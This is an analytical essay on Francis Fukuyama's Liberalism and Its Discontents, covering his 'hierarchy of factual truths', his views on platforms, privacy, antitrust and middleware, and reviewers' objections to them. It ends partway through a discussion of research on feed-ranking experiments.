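# Francis Fukuyama's Liberalism and Its Discontents on technology, free speech and shared facts

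## The book's defence of liberalism and its claim that free debate needs agreed facts

In *Liberalism and Its Discontents* (2022), the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama defends classical liberalism against critics on the right and the left. Much of the book concerns economics, identity and the nation. Fukuyama also claims that people in a free society can disagree about how to live but still need some common way of settling what is true.

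Fukuyama works at Stanford University and is best known for *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), in which he suggested that liberal democracy might be the final form of human government. Early in his career he worked for the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and advised the Reagan administration. Jacobin magazine's *Francis Fukuyama* (2026) introduced him as a Democrat who now calls himself, with some qualifications, a social democrat.

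Profile published the book in Britain on 17 March 2022, and Farrar, Straus and Giroux published it in the United States on 10 May. The American edition has 192 pages (New York Journal of Books, *Liberalism and Its Discontents*). Mills counted 154 of them as prose (*Saving Liberalism from Itself*, 2022). Fukuyama did not intend to write a policy book. He told an audience at the Washington bookshop Politics and Prose that policies are "downstream of ideas and culture", and that he wanted to get the ideas right first (Coconote, *Understanding and Protecting Liberalism Today*, machine transcript).

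Fukuyama defines liberalism on the book's first page as the doctrine, dating from the second half of the seventeenth century, that favours "the limitation of the powers of governments through law and ultimately constitutions", with institutions to protect individual rights (quoted in a hostile review in The Upheaval, a Substack newsletter). The law binds even an elected executive. He does not mean the American left, the pro-market parties called liberal in Europe, or libertarianism, which he regards as hostile to the state across the board. Sweden and the United States both count as liberal, despite their very different welfare states, because both protect individual rights by law. A country can even be liberal without being a democracy. Fukuyama (2020) gives nineteenth-century Germany as an example in *Liberalism and Its Discontents*, an earlier essay with the same title as the book.

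### Tolerance and its two distortions

Fukuyama defends liberalism on moral grounds, because it protects each person's capacity to choose, and on economic grounds, because it promotes growth. His argument about facts starts from a third defence, which is practical and the oldest of the three. Protestants and Catholics in Europe had fought for about 150 years over whose account of the good life the state should enforce. Writers such as Thomas Hobbes and John Locke concluded that politics should pursue the more modest goal of keeping people alive and secure.

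*Francis Fukuyama — Liberalism and Its Discontents* (Labaree, 2022) quotes Fukuyama as writing that "you do not have to agree with your fellow citizens" about what matters most, only accept that each person decides it without interference from you or the state. He calls these matters final ends, meaning what a life is for, what God requires and what is worth wanting for its own sake. Moving them from politics into private life "lowers the temperature". Talking to Mounk in *Francis Fukuyama’s Defense of Liberalism*, he gave the American First Amendment as an example. A believer may argue with a neighbour to try to convert him, but may not use power over him to force the conversion.

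In the 2020 essay, Fukuyama does not extend this tolerance to people who attack the principle of tolerance or turn to violence. In the book, as The Upheaval quotes him, he adds that liberal societies "cannot be neutral" about the values they need to remain liberal. So he never proposed a state with no common commitments, and the demand for agreed facts is one more such commitment.

Fukuyama blames liberalism's present troubles on people who took a sound liberal idea too far. He thinks economists such as Milton Friedman were right that markets are efficient and that governments in the 1970s regulated too much. But their school became hostile to the state as such, a position he calls neoliberalism, and he counts steep inequality and the 2008 financial crisis among the results.

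On the left, the sound idea was personal autonomy, which once meant freedom to choose within an existing moral framework. Fukuyama argues that under the influence of the philosopher John Rawls, it came to mean freedom to choose the framework too. He traces modern identity politics, which is based on membership in groups defined by traits such as race or gender, partly to this change. He supports identity politics when a marginalised group demands equal treatment, as the American civil rights movement did, but rejects it when activists treat group membership as more important than anything a person has done as an individual.

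### How distrust of science moved from left to right

Fukuyama tells a similar story about truth in *The Critique of Rationality*, the sixth of ten chapters listed at Obalkyknih.cz, a Czech book site.

Fukuyama begins with the fact that modern liberalism and modern natural science appeared at around the same time, and he thinks they belong together. Mills quotes him on the "distinctive cognitive mode" of science, which is the belief that a real world exists outside the human mind, and that people can understand it by experiment and then use what they learn. Carl Mitcham, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Moderation to the Barricades*, quotes Fukuyama's explanation that this outlook defeated superstition because science "could produce repeatable results". An experiment comes out the same way for a Protestant as for a Catholic, so it can end a dispute between them that an appeal to scripture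 could not.

The liberal case for free speech relies on the same hope. In a free marketplace of ideas, Fukuyama writes in another sentence that Mitcham quotes, good ideas "will in the end drive out bad ones through deliberation and evidence". This depends heavily on people being willing to accept evidence. Two people who disagree about whether a vaccine is safe can make progress if certain results would change their minds. But if each dismisses every unwelcome result as the other side's propaganda, further talk is useless, and the bad idea lasts for as long as it has supporters.

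Fukuyama thinks people can agree on facts even though everyone has a subjective window on the world. When a member of the bookshop audience pressed him on objectivity, he replied that the street outside was Connecticut Avenue, and that nobody could make it Wisconsin Avenue by holding a different opinion. He described science as a social process for getting past subjectivity, in which people bring evidence that refutes a position, and later evidence may refute the position that replaced it. The process has no end point, but he believes it moves closer to the truth.

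The thinkers he criticises doubted that this process is as impartial as it looks. According to a reviewer for the magazine Chronicles, Fukuyama traces their ideas from the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure through the French theorists Roland Barthes and Jacques Derrida, who held that language shapes what people take to be real and that elites can therefore manipulate it. Fukuyama also draws on Friedrich Nietzsche's remark that "there are no facts, only interpretations", and his view that once belief in God has gone, power is the only universal measure of value left.

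The central figure, however, is the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault. Fukuyama told the bookshop audience that, in Foucault's account, rulers could once order the death of a subject who displeased them, whereas modern rulers use scientific language to persuade their subjects that something is true when it merely serves the interests of an elite. Foucault applied this idea to madness, prisons and homosexuality and, Fukuyama said, to virtually everything by the end of his career.

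Fukuyama knows this school at first hand, having attended Derrida's lectures and a seminar with Barthes and, as an undergraduate, met Foucault. He told Matthew Reisz in *Francis Fukuyama* (2022) that the argument "begins with a real insight", because groups have used the language of scientific objectivity to impose views that suited them. His examples include scientific racism and the economics of Friedman's Chicago school, whose practitioners believed they were describing nature but, in his view, were siding with capital against labour. He objects that Foucault gave no criterion for telling manipulated science from honest science. Without one, a person who has learned to be suspicious has as much reason to doubt a careful drug trial as to doubt scientific racism.

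During the COVID-19 pandemic, Fukuyama heard the same suspicion from the populist right. Conservatives said that the officials who recommended masks and vaccines were serving elites who wanted power over ordinary people, rather than reporting scientific findings. It is less certain how the idea reached the right. Fukuyama once wrote on his blog that he doubted anyone around Donald Trump had read Foucault, and a professor replied that at least three people in the Trump White House had written about Foucault. That doesn't establish that Foucault influenced them, and Fukuyama himself had supposed that Trump's circle reached a similar conclusion because it was politically useful.

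Other critics dispute the book's philosophy. Crispin Sartwell, in Splice Today's *Why They Suck* (2022), objects that neither Nietzsche nor Foucault was a straightforward relativist. He accuses Fukuyama of confusing the view that truths emerge only within a language or culture with the view that whatever anyone believes is true for that person. Mills objects that Fukuyama treats induction, verifiability and falsification as parts of one scientific method, although philosophers have offered them as rival accounts of what science does.

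These objections seem substantially right, and they weaken the book as intellectual history. They do less damage to its conclusion, which depends only on the premise that many people now treat factual findings as moves in a struggle for power, wherever they learned to do so. The history would matter more to someone trying to reduce this distrust, because refuting Foucault will not help people who never got it from him.

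In the passage that Sartwell quotes, Fukuyama warns that postmodernism has carried society "from moral to cognitive relativism". Liberals can live with moral relativism, or at least with citizens who will never agree on moral truths. Fukuyama is more careful in a later essay, *What's Wrong with Liberalism*, where he says that a state can stay neutral between religious traditions without anyone having to think them all equally good. Cognitive relativism, which he also calls epistemic relativism, extends the disagreement to factual questions, such as whether a vaccine is safe or who won the 2020 presidential election. He told the bookshop audience that citizens who cannot agree on those questions cannot deliberate. He added that the internet had made the problem much worse by letting anyone publish without passing a gatekeeper.

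### The hierarchy of factual truths

Fukuyama concludes, in words that The Upheaval quotes, that liberal societies "agree to disagree about final ends" but cannot last without a "hierarchy of factual truths". Such a hierarchy would rank factual claims by how people arrived at them and checked them. He does not ask for unanimity or an official list of truths.

Fukuyama assigns the ranking to "elites of various sorts", whom Keating (2023), in *Francis Fukuyama on the Retreat from Classical Liberalism*, names as the courts, the scientific community and professional journalists. Their claim to trust rests on their procedures. Scientific journals have other specialists review papers before publication, and retract those found to be fraudulent or based on bad evidence. Responsible news organisations check facts and withdraw stories that prove false. Some reviewers have called this rule by experts,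 but ranking a view low does not ban it. Fukuyama told a questioner at the bookshop that nobody can remain a liberal while simply forbidding certain right-wing voices.

He also requires these elites to "act independently of those holding political power". By his definition of liberalism, the law exists to restrain the government, so the government cannot also judge facts that might count against it, such as whether it lost an election. This is why, in the 2020 essay, he was so concerned about populist leaders who packed courts with their supporters or called the press "enemies of the people".

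In his bookshop talk, Fukuyama gave an example of the alternative. The Chinese authorities had locked down a city of 25 million people for two months, which he attributed to Xi Jinping's refusal to admit a mistake about COVID. That motive is Fukuyama's guess, but the case illustrates his concern that a factual error can persist because nobody outside the leadership has the authority to correct it.

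The public-health agencies that recommended masks and vaccines, Fukuyama's favourite example, are part of the government, so doubting them is different from dismissing an independent body such as a court or a journal. The research behind a recommendation can be independent if people other than the officials carried it out and checked it. Fukuyama's argument supports trust in an agency's advice only as far as that research supports the advice.

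Fukuyama accepts that all these institutions are "periodically shown to be wrong or biased", but he denies that they should therefore lose their privileged standing or that any rival opinion on the internet becomes just as valid. Part of his reasoning is that a journal that retracts a false paper has shown that it can find its errors, while the author of an anonymous post usually has no way to do so. The journal's mistake also doesn't make the post true. However, the same argument would not justify a high rank for a journal that was wrong most of the time or never retracted anything.

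Fukuyama writes, for example, that a man's story about what a treatment did for his relatives should not have the same standing as a large randomised trial. The relatives might have recovered anyway. If nine people in ten recover from an illness within two weeks whatever they take, there is about a 73% chance that three sick relatives given a useless remedy will all recover in that time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). If a thousand families each tried the remedy on three relatives, about 730 families could report that all three recovered, and the other 270 would be less likely to mention it.

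Now suppose that researchers randomly assign 20,000 patients, half to the treatment and half to a placebo, and that 93 per cent of the first group recover against 90 per cent of the second. Because the assignment was random, the groups should be closely alike in age, wealth, general health and anything else that affects recovery. If the treatment had no effect, groups this large would differ by more than about 0.8 of a percentage point only one time in twenty. A gap of three points is therefore strong evidence that the treatment works, at least for people like those in the trial. The man may be honest, and his relatives did get better, but he can't know what would have happened to them without the remedy. The researchers can use the placebo group to get a good estimate of how their treated patients would have done without the treatment.

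The trial does not settle whether a government should make the treatment compulsory. That depends partly on other facts, such as how common the side effects are and whether treated people pass the illness on less often, and studies of those questions can be ranked in the same way. But someone must also decide how much a person's say over his own body should weigh against the risk to his neighbours, and no trial measures that. A reader could accept every figure in the trial and still be persuaded by the reviewer at The Upheaval, who argues against compulsion by quoting Locke's view that every man may follow "what course he likes best" in matters of bodily health.

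Fukuyama, however, complained to Mounk that opponents of mask and vaccine mandates set individual choice above any collective good, even where the health of family and friends was at stake. This charge differs from the one about Foucault. Someone who says the scientists are lying rejects the ranking of facts, but a person who believes them and still objects to a mandate disagrees with Fukuyama about ends, and his own account of tolerance allows that disagreement.

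## What the technology chapter says about platforms, speech and privacy

Fukuyama discusses the internet in the chapter "Technology, Privacy, and Freedom of Speech". According to Mitcham's summary in Issues in Science and Technology, he complains that platforms let misinformation, lies and conspiracy theories spread quickly and widely, and that they make scientific knowledge harder to share.

The book sets a high value on free speech. Fukuyama writes, in a sentence that The Upheaval quotes, that freedom of speech "implies a freedom to think" and is the basis of the other freedoms a liberal order protects. He tied this to his moral defence of liberalism in *Can Liberalism Survive?* (2022), a conversation with Andrew Kelly of the festival Bristol Ideas a week after the British publication. He said that a government that tells citizens what to think does not treat them as adults. Free speech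 also has practical value, because a man who may not say in public that the police took his house unlawfully gets little use from his right to own it.

Yet Fukuyama also thinks speech has to be "governed by a host of norms", some set by the state and others "much better enforced by private entities". His other writings suggest examples of both. The state punishes incitement to violence and lets people sue for defamation. Journals and newspapers enforce their own standards through peer review and fact-checking.

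Fukuyama can consistently want private bodies to enforce norms and still fear private power over speech, provided that no one body is too large to avoid. An author rejected by one journal can try another, but a politician removed from Facebook has few other ways to reach the same audience. In *Comparative Media Regulation in the United States and Europe*, Fukuyama and Grotto argue that Google and Facebook now hold a position like that of the old television networks. Most democracies regulated television heavily because there were few broadcasters, but largely left newspaper content alone because many papers competed.

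### Four threats to deliberation

Early enthusiasts believed that governments could not control the internet. The activist John Perry Barlow told governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather", and others compared online censorship to nailing jelly to a wall. Fukuyama and Grotto thought China might prove Barlow wrong, since its government planned to monitor citizens' behaviour with AI and large data sets. According to Keating, Fukuyama cites China and Russia in the book as states that use technology for control and surveillance.

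Censorship damages deliberation by removing evidence and objections before anyone can weigh them. Surveillance can have the same result, because someone who expects the police to read a message may never send it. Fukuyama told Kelly that authoritarian governments had also used the internet against democracies, to undermine their confidence in themselves, and that extremists inside those democracies had used it too.

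Fukuyama is more worried about private owners in Italy, Hungary and Turkey. Keating reports that he thinks oligarchs there use their control of the media to cement their political power and their families' wealth. The obvious Italian example is Silvio Berlusconi, who served as prime minister while his family's company controlled the largest private television group. An owner in that position influences what voters learn about his conduct and, if they re-elect him, can use public office to protect the business.

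European governments have long worried about concentrated control of the media. Fukuyama and Grotto write that the former Resistance leaders who ran France after the war thought press barons had gained too much control, and introduced state aid to shield newspapers from the market. In Germany, the Allies put broadcasting under the individual federal states so that no single political actor could monopolise it.

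A large platform has more power than an ordinary press owner because it carries nearly everyone's speech and decides how widely each post spreads. Fukuyama raised this concern in *The Future of Platform Power* (2021), a reply to critics in the Journal of Democracy. He was glad that Twitter and Facebook removed Donald Trump after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. But he thought private companies' power to silence a major political voice should trouble any supporter of liberal democracy, and noted that it had troubled the German chancellor Angela Merkel and the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. He asked readers who trusted Twitter under Jack Dorsey to imagine it under a tycoon like Rupert Murdoch. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, seven months after the book came out in Britain.

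Platforms distort debate partly by amplifying some claims, so that readers mistake the views they see most often for the views most people hold. They also distort it by removing material, which is harder to notice. Fukuyama cited reports that platforms had suppressed critics of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and pro-Palestinian posts during the 2021 conflict in Gaza. He said that platforms often removed material questionably because governments or politicians, many of them authoritarian, demanded it. In those cases the state uses a company's power over speech to censor.

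His remaining worry is that the internet provides, as he writes in the book, "an unlimited number of channels for disinformation to spread". In a review for the Cato Institute (2022), the economist Pierre Lemieux reports that Fukuyama describes fantasy worlds such as QAnon, the belief that Trump was fighting a secret ring of child abusers among the powerful. With so many channels, a believer who meets a refutation in one place can go to another where nobody mentions it. Fukuyama told Kelly that a search on whether COVID vaccines work would return 10,000 sites calling them a conspiracy. That number was surely an offhand guess, but even one such site is enough for a reader who wants to disbelieve.

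Corrections have also become less effective. In Stanford CDDRL's *Democracy World with Francis Fukuyama*, Fukuyama complained that people answered fact-checks by the New York Times and CNN with claims whose only basis was that "someone had said it on the Internet". The supply of reliable reporting has shrunk too. He told Kelly that most American newspapers depended on classified advertisements until the website Craigslist took that business away. When a town's paper closes, nobody investigates the council, and residents take less part in local affairs.

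A country can have too few gatekeepers and too many channels at the same time, but fixing one problem may worsen the other. Ten competing platforms would weaken any one owner but also give QAnon more places to recruit. Fukuyama's remedies mostly address concentrated power.

### Privacy and the fear of exposure

Fukuyama wants to protect people's personal information from companies as well as governments. In his 2021 reply, he agreed with one critic, Nathalie Maréchal, that the platforms abuse their users' right to privacy. He added that this gives them a huge competitive advantage, because a company can use data from one market to dominate the next.

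Fukuyama supported a national privacy law for the United States but did not expect it to reduce the platforms' political power. Facebook and Google already held vast amounts of data, so a law modeled on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation might hurt new competitors more than it hurt them. The newcomers would have to start collecting data under the stricter rules.

Other citizens can threaten open discussion too. Lemieux reports that Fukuyama thinks social media have amplified cancel culture, meaning campaigns to punish or exclude people for their opinions. In a passage from the book that appears in NBR's *After the end of history comes the battle for liberalism*, Fukuyama writes that dissenters from progressive orthodoxy have been removed from positions of influence, "often not by governments but by powerful organisations". He told Kelly that as a professor he could see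 the chilling effect at universities, especially on discussion of race, gender and sexual orientation. He also criticised the right for responding with laws on what schools and universities may teach.

Online exposure makes this fear more reasonable. Suppose a student tries out a clumsy argument about immigration in a seminar of twelve people. In the past, the others would have answered it, and she might have dropped it by the following week. Now, if one of them posts a recording, thousands of strangers can judge her by it, and an employer may find it years later. The other students see this and keep their own doubtful ideas to themselves, so they lose the chance to find out why some of those ideas are wrong.

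Fukuyama does not think all exposure is harmful. He told Kelly that trust in institutions has fallen partly because people know more about them. Priests had probably abused children for centuries, he said, and the Catholic Church had been able to hide it. An argument for privacy would be a bad one if it protected the Church's secrets as much as the student's remark, so the case for privacy depends heavily on who is hiding what from whom.

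A reviewer for the Australian site Crikey objected that Fukuyama simply asserts that free speech takes priority over privacy and property because speech does not injure anyone, and adds caveats only later. The objection is strongest when speech and privacy conflict, as when someone publishes a colleague's private message. Fukuyama's argument about individual choice supports both the publisher's right to speak and the colleague's right to privacy, so it does not by itself determine which should prevail.

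### Antitrust, and his own doubts about it

According to Keating, the book proposes enforcing antitrust law, which restrains monopolies, rather than having the state regulate private actors directly. Lemieux, who rejects this remedy, says it targets the "private power" of media organisations and internet platforms. Fukuyama and Grotto had already argued that fair competition among ideas depends partly on competition among the companies that carry them. In their view, if there were more platforms, each would have less reach, and no official would have to decide which posts were true.

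European governments have been more willing to regulate content. A 2018 French law set up a fast court procedure for complaints about false news before elections. It also let the broadcasting regulator withdraw the licence of a broadcaster that spreads false news for a foreign government. Germany's Network Enforcement Act required platforms themselves to decide whether material that users reported was unlawful. Fukuyama and Grotto concluded that content regulation would be very hard politically in the United States.

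However, in 2021, the year before the book appeared, Fukuyama had given good reasons to doubt antitrust. He wrote that stricter enforcement might repair some economic harms but would not directly address the political ones, and that antitrust cases move extremely slowly. He thought even a break-up like the telephone company AT&T's would probably fail because of network economies. People join the social network their friends already use, so if a court split Facebook into five, users might gather again on whichever piece grew fastest. These doubts considerably weaken the book's main remedy and help explain why he had put more hope in a different one.

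### How middleware would change a feed

Middleware is independent software between a platform and its users that lets each user choose who filters and ranks the content. It was the central proposal of the Stanford Working Group on Platform Scale, to which Fukuyama belonged. The group wanted Twitter, Facebook and Google to hand the moderation of political content to competing middleware companies. Fukuyama summarised the group's work in "Making the Internet Safe for Democracy" (Journal of Democracy, April 2021).

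Maria, an invented user, follows 400 accounts. They have posted 2,000 items since yesterday, and she will read about forty. The platform currently removes pornography and graphic violence, scores the rest with a formula she cannot inspect, and shows her the forty items with the highest scores. A post claiming that officials faked an election count ranks third because thousands of people have already shared it.

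Under the fullest version of middleware, the platform would still remove the pornography and violence, but a company that Maria had picked would rank the rest. Hers favours sources with a good record of correcting their mistakes. The election post stays on the platform, but it drops to six-hundredth place in her feed and she never sees it. Her brother prefers a company that looks for stories the mainstream press ignores, and he finds the same post at the top of his feed.

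By July 2021, the group had decided that only a lighter version was politically feasible, in which the platform would still serve the content and the middleware would add information to it. Fukuyama compared this with the warning labels Twitter had begun to use and with NewsGuard, a browser extension that rates the credibility of news sources. Maria would again see the election post in third place, but with a note that its source was unreliable.

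That concession is much larger than it may sound, because Fukuyama had said that policy should deal with the artificial amplification of toxic content and the deliberate silencing of political voices. A label tells Maria more about a post, but the platform still chose to show it to her. Middleware also can't label a post that the platform has taken down. Fukuyama recognized the problem with removals but left open whether middleware should be able to block posts, or whether platforms should stop removing them and let middleware label them instead.

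His Stanford colleague Daphne Keller raised several practical problems, most of which Fukuyama accepted:

- A small company might not be able to process the enormous volume of posts. He wondered whether AI could help and said that nobody knew.
- Curation costs money, so the group thought a law would have to make platforms share some of their advertising revenue with middleware companies.
- On Facebook, people mostly share with circles of friends. If Maria let a company read her feed, it would also read what her friends had written for her, and it was unclear how it could do so without permission from all of them.

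Fukuyama added that someone would have to separate political content from other content, at a time when even sport and mask-wearing had become political.

### The dispute with the critics

The Journal of Democracy published four responses to his article. Three of them, by Robert Faris and Joan Donovan, by Maréchal, and by Dipayan Ghosh and Ramesh Srinivasan, argued in different ways that middleware would not curb the spread of toxic content and might even increase it. Someone like Maria's brother, who already believes the election was stolen, could choose a company that feeds the belief, and other companies could make money by competing for him. Faris and Donovan also accused Fukuyama of effectively dismissing the threat from people who use open forums to manipulate debate and harass marginalised groups out of it.

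Fukuyama replied that this was the central threat to American democracy. But he thought it came from political, economic and cultural forces as well as technology, and that neither public nor private power could legitimately suppress it. The First Amendment protects speech that is untrue, scurrilous or hostile to democracy, as long as it does not incite violence or crime. He could not see how Ghosh and Srinivasan's wish to stamp out hate speech even on small platforms was compatible with the First Amendment.

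The constitutional argument works better against governments than against companies. The First Amendment does not stop Facebook from deleting a lawful post, so Fukuyama needs another basis for his case against private suppression, and he uses scale. Scale is a reasonable basis for worrying about Facebook, but a much weaker one for objecting to a small forum that chooses to ban hate speech.

Fukuyama also argued that middleware was more politically feasible than a modern Fairness Doctrine, the former federal rule that required American broadcasters to provide balanced coverage. He asked whether a new version would require balance about the claim that the 2020 election was stolen, which perhaps a third of Americans believed. Middleware did not obviously favour either party.

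None of this refutes the prediction that middleware would make toxic content worse, and Fukuyama conceded that it might deepen polarisation for some people. He and his critics disagreed mainly about the purpose of a remedy. His critics judged middleware by how much harmful material would reach people, while Fukuyama wanted to take decisions about content away from a handful of companies without giving them to the state, and was prepared to let some users choose badly. The group hoped to show a prototype by the end of 2021, and he wrote that the only way to find out whether the problems had solutions was to try.

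### The marketplace-of-ideas clip

Fukuyama's opponents have since drawn attention to a video clip in which he appears to give up on free speech. *A Free and Open Internet Is a Threat to the Establishment*, an article in Mises Wire, quotes the clip at length. He calls freedom of speech and the marketplace of ideas "18th century notions that really have been belied" by much of what has happened in recent decades. Mises Wire, whose publisher promotes free-market economics, took this as an establishment figure's admission that he wanted censorship. The article says the clip had gone viral the week before but doesn't give the date or event of the recording, so it is unclear whether he spoke before or after the book came out.

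In the clip, Fukuyama states his diagnosis more bluntly than in his published work but does not contradict it. The remark sounds like a reversal of the book's sentence about good ideas driving out bad ones, but Mitcham quotes that sentence when describing what liberals have traditionally believed, and Fukuyama may have been describing that belief without fully sharing it. He had certainly lost some confidence by July 2021, when he wrote that the marketplace of ideas "has indeed failed", largely because big platforms could distort it.

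There is more tension over the remedy. In the clip, Fukuyama says that Americans could "push the boundaries a bit", and that one could imagine a law closer to Germany's, under which the government designates something as hate speech and prevents its spread. He then asks how anyone could achieve that politically. He made the same point in 2021, writing that countries such as Germany and Denmark could regulate the internet because their citizens agreed more with one another and trusted their governments.

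But in 2021 Fukuyama also objected on principle, saying he would not give up the right to free expression to cure toxic politics. If a law made more speech illegal, the government could suppress that speech while leaving lawful speech alone, but this would defeat the purpose of the principle. If he was recommending the German model, the clip conflicts with that position and with the book's preference for antitrust. The words Mises Wire quotes describe the model without recommending it.

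Some people friendlier to Fukuyama have also noticed a shift. Jacob Mchangama, who defends a broad right to free speech, told Mounk he thought Fukuyama had changed his tone and now wanted stricter regulation of social media, though he was more certain of this about the writer Anne Applebaum. Fukuyama's essay *Liberal Practice*, about the campus speech disputes that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, is some evidence on the other side. Its opening summary calls attacks on free speech at universities a serious issue, but government-led efforts to restrict free thought "a larger concern".

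## How reviewers answered, and what the evidence shows

Reviewers of *Liberalism and Its Discontents* mostly argued about neoliberalism, identity politics and the end of history. Of seventeen reviews, only five discuss the internet or misinformation for a paragraph or more. Schoenfeld (2022), in *Defending Liberalism From the Right and Left*, omits the subject, as do The Nation's *The Liberal Discontents of Francis Fukuyama* and the review from the Illiberalism Studies Program.

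Reviewers who mentioned the argument about technology and free speech seldom disagreed with it. Mitcham, in Issues in Science and Technology, and Nicholas Misukanis, in Commonweal, each only summarise it in a paragraph. The reviewer for Chronicles, who dislikes the book's politics, still thinks that Fukuyama "justifiably sounds an alarm" about new technologies and free speech. Misukanis, however, calls the recommendations the weakest part of the book. It is hard to see how urging both sides to agree on objective truth would restrain a leader like Hungary's Viktor Orbán, whom Misukanis accuses of producing misinformation in bulk.

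Three hostile reviewers went further and attacked Fukuyama's views on expertise, private power and harmful speech.

### Who may rank facts

N. S. Lyons, who writes The Upheaval, interprets the hierarchy of factual truths as a rule about who may speak. In Lyons's reading, Fukuyama welcomes a diversity of opinions "just so long as those opinions aren't wrong", and lets elites decide which ones are.

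Fukuyama writes as though the elites who rank facts were already independent of government. Lyons has good reason to question this, since many scientists live on government grants and many reporters depend on officials for their stories. Lyons also notes that Fukuyama defends using courts and bureaucracies, instead of legislatures, to advance civil rights in the United States, because voters had not always chosen liberal policies. A reader of both passages could conclude that experts should overrule the public whenever it gets something wrong.

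Mills, who admires much of the book, is surprised that Fukuyama never answers a related criticism. Critics have long said that liberalism hands politics over to experts whose "disinterested" advice hides disagreements about what politics is for. Mills suggests that Fukuyama could have replied, in keeping with the rest of the book, that rule by experts is one more sound liberal idea that people have taken too far.

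Fukuyama's best reply to Lyons is that an institution deserves its rank only if it is independent and corrects its errors. This makes the hierarchy less comfortable for elites than Lyons supposes, but someone has to check whether each institution meets these conditions, and Fukuyama doesn't explain who.

People can still make a claim that experts rank low, as when a doctor whose paper a journal rejects publishes it online and argues for it on the radio. The danger comes when whoever controls a platform or broadcaster enforces the ranking. In February 2021, Facebook began to remove posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made. It dropped the rule in May, by which time prominent scientists were calling for a proper investigation of the virus's origin. The rule made a claim that experts ranked low much harder to discuss, just when discussion might have shown whether the ranking was right.

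The hierarchy depends on free speech, because people can only correct a mistaken ranking if someone is free to keep disputing it. So a liberal who accepts Fukuyama's second condition has a strong reason to oppose what Facebook did. Lyons is wrong about what the hierarchy implies but right to be suspicious of how powerful people might use it.

### Whether private power needs breaking up

In his Cato Institute review, Pierre Lemieux denies that platforms have the lasting power Fukuyama fears. He argues that no company can keep its market power unless government regulation protects it from competitors. His example is MySpace, once the largest social network. News Corporation bought it for half a billion dollars in 2005, and it soon lost its users to Facebook.

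MySpace's collapse shows that a leading network can fail, but it happened when most people had not yet joined any network. Facebook later had far more users and enough money to buy challengers, including Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014.

American courts have since reached different conclusions about Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, partly by paying Apple and other companies to make it the default search engine. No regulation forced Apple to sign its contract with Google, so the ruling counts against Lemieux's general claim. In September 2025, Mehta restricted such contracts and ordered Google to share some data with competitors, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser.

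Meta did better against the Federal Trade Commission, which had sued in December 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the commission had not proved that Meta still held a monopoly, since it now had to compete with TikTok and YouTube. TikTok is a strong example for Lemieux's argument, because it had taken a large share of people's time without any court breaking up Facebook.

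These rulings support the doubts about antitrust Fukuyama expressed before the book appeared. Both cases took nearly five years to reach these decisions, and neither judge ordered a break-up. The legal question was also narrower than Fukuyama's. Boasberg had to decide whether Meta dominated a market, and a company can face real competition for users and still have the power to cut a politician off from millions of them.

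More competition might not solve that problem. Within a week of the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube had all suspended Donald Trump, although they were separate companies competing for the same advertisers. This is awkward for Lemieux, who relies on competition to limit private power, and at least as awkward for Fukuyama, whose main remedy in the book is more competition.

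Lemieux also argues that a person's irrational opinions threaten others mostly when they turn into votes, and votes turn into state coercion. He would therefore limit what majorities can decide, since a man who believes in QAnon can do his neighbours little harm through politics if the government has little power over them. He thinks the more capable state Fukuyama wants would make things worse.

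This argument explains why a libertarian might worry less about misinformation than Fukuyama does. But even a very small state needs courts that can find out what happened and elections whose losers accept the count. Lemieux also makes an exception for "open mob violence". The people who broke into the Capitol made their belief about the election dangerous without winning a vote.

He adds that interfering with speech requires agreement on ends, which Fukuyama says a liberal society can do without. That would be a good objection to a law against false news, but it works less well against antitrust, since a judge can limit a company's size without judging what its users say. Law & Liberty's *No Alternatives to Liberalism* defends free-market economists against some of Fukuyama's criticisms but calls his advice sound, and that advice includes stronger antitrust laws.

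### Whether speech can injure

Guy Rundle complained in Crikey that Fukuyama assumes speech does no injury. Rundle argues that a classical liberal could defend some limits on speech by starting from property, which liberals have always protected.

Rundle argues that insults disrupt work more than they used to because work has changed. A man who banged metal or added up figures for a living was hurt by a racist insult but could probably carry on. Someone redesigning an advertisement or finishing an essay needs their whole mind for it, and one nasty remark can ruin the day's work. Rundle concludes that a person's sense of self is now partly a tool of their trade, and so a kind of property. Trigger warnings and bans on certain speech would then resemble gates and fences, which liberals accept without complaint.

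Fukuyama argues that anyone who has suffered real violence, such as a punch in the face, knows that words have no comparable effect. But that only shows that words usually do less harm than physical violence. A thief who takes a bicycle also does less harm than a man who breaks someone's jaw, and the law punishes both. The law already treats some speech as an injury, as when a newspaper destroys a surgeon's practice with a false story about her patients.

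The comparison to fences would protect listeners from too much, including accurate criticism. A harsh but accurate review may stop a novelist from writing for a month, and a colleague who finds an error in an engineer's calculations may spoil his week. If a ruined day's work were enough to make speech a trespass, both could demand silence from people telling them the truth. Speakers also have no visible boundary like a fence, because they often can't know in advance which remark will wound a particular listener.

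Rundle accepts that a pluralist society has to act as if speech could not harm, even though it can, and he rejects the idea that possible harm to a transgender person justifies forbidding all discussion of gender identity. His position is therefore closer to Fukuyama's than his tone suggests. Fukuyama wants private bodies to enforce norms, and an employer who forbids racist abuse in the office is doing that. The two would disagree about a rule that protected people from an unwelcome factual claim, because a society with such a rule could no longer find out whether the claim was true.

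### Whether platforms erode shared facts

These disputes are about what a liberal society should do if Fukuyama is right about platforms. Whether he is right is partly an empirical question, though he does not blame platforms alone.

First Things' *Fukuyama v. Fukuyama* has the fullest discussion of Fukuyama's explanation for why misleading posts are so popular despite being so unreliable. He attributes their popularity to motivated reasoning, the tendency to pick the version of reality one prefers. If he is right, the problem starts with people's existing preferences, and platforms mainly make the preferred version easier to find. Changing what a platform shows should then change people's views to some degree, which researchers can test.

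Early experiments gave little support to the view that social media algorithms cause polarisation. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta changed what some Facebook and Instagram users saw. As Stray, Baker and colleagues describe in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), the teams tried reducing reshared posts, showing less from like-minded sources, removing political advertisements and showing posts in chronological order. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or the other political attitudes they measured.

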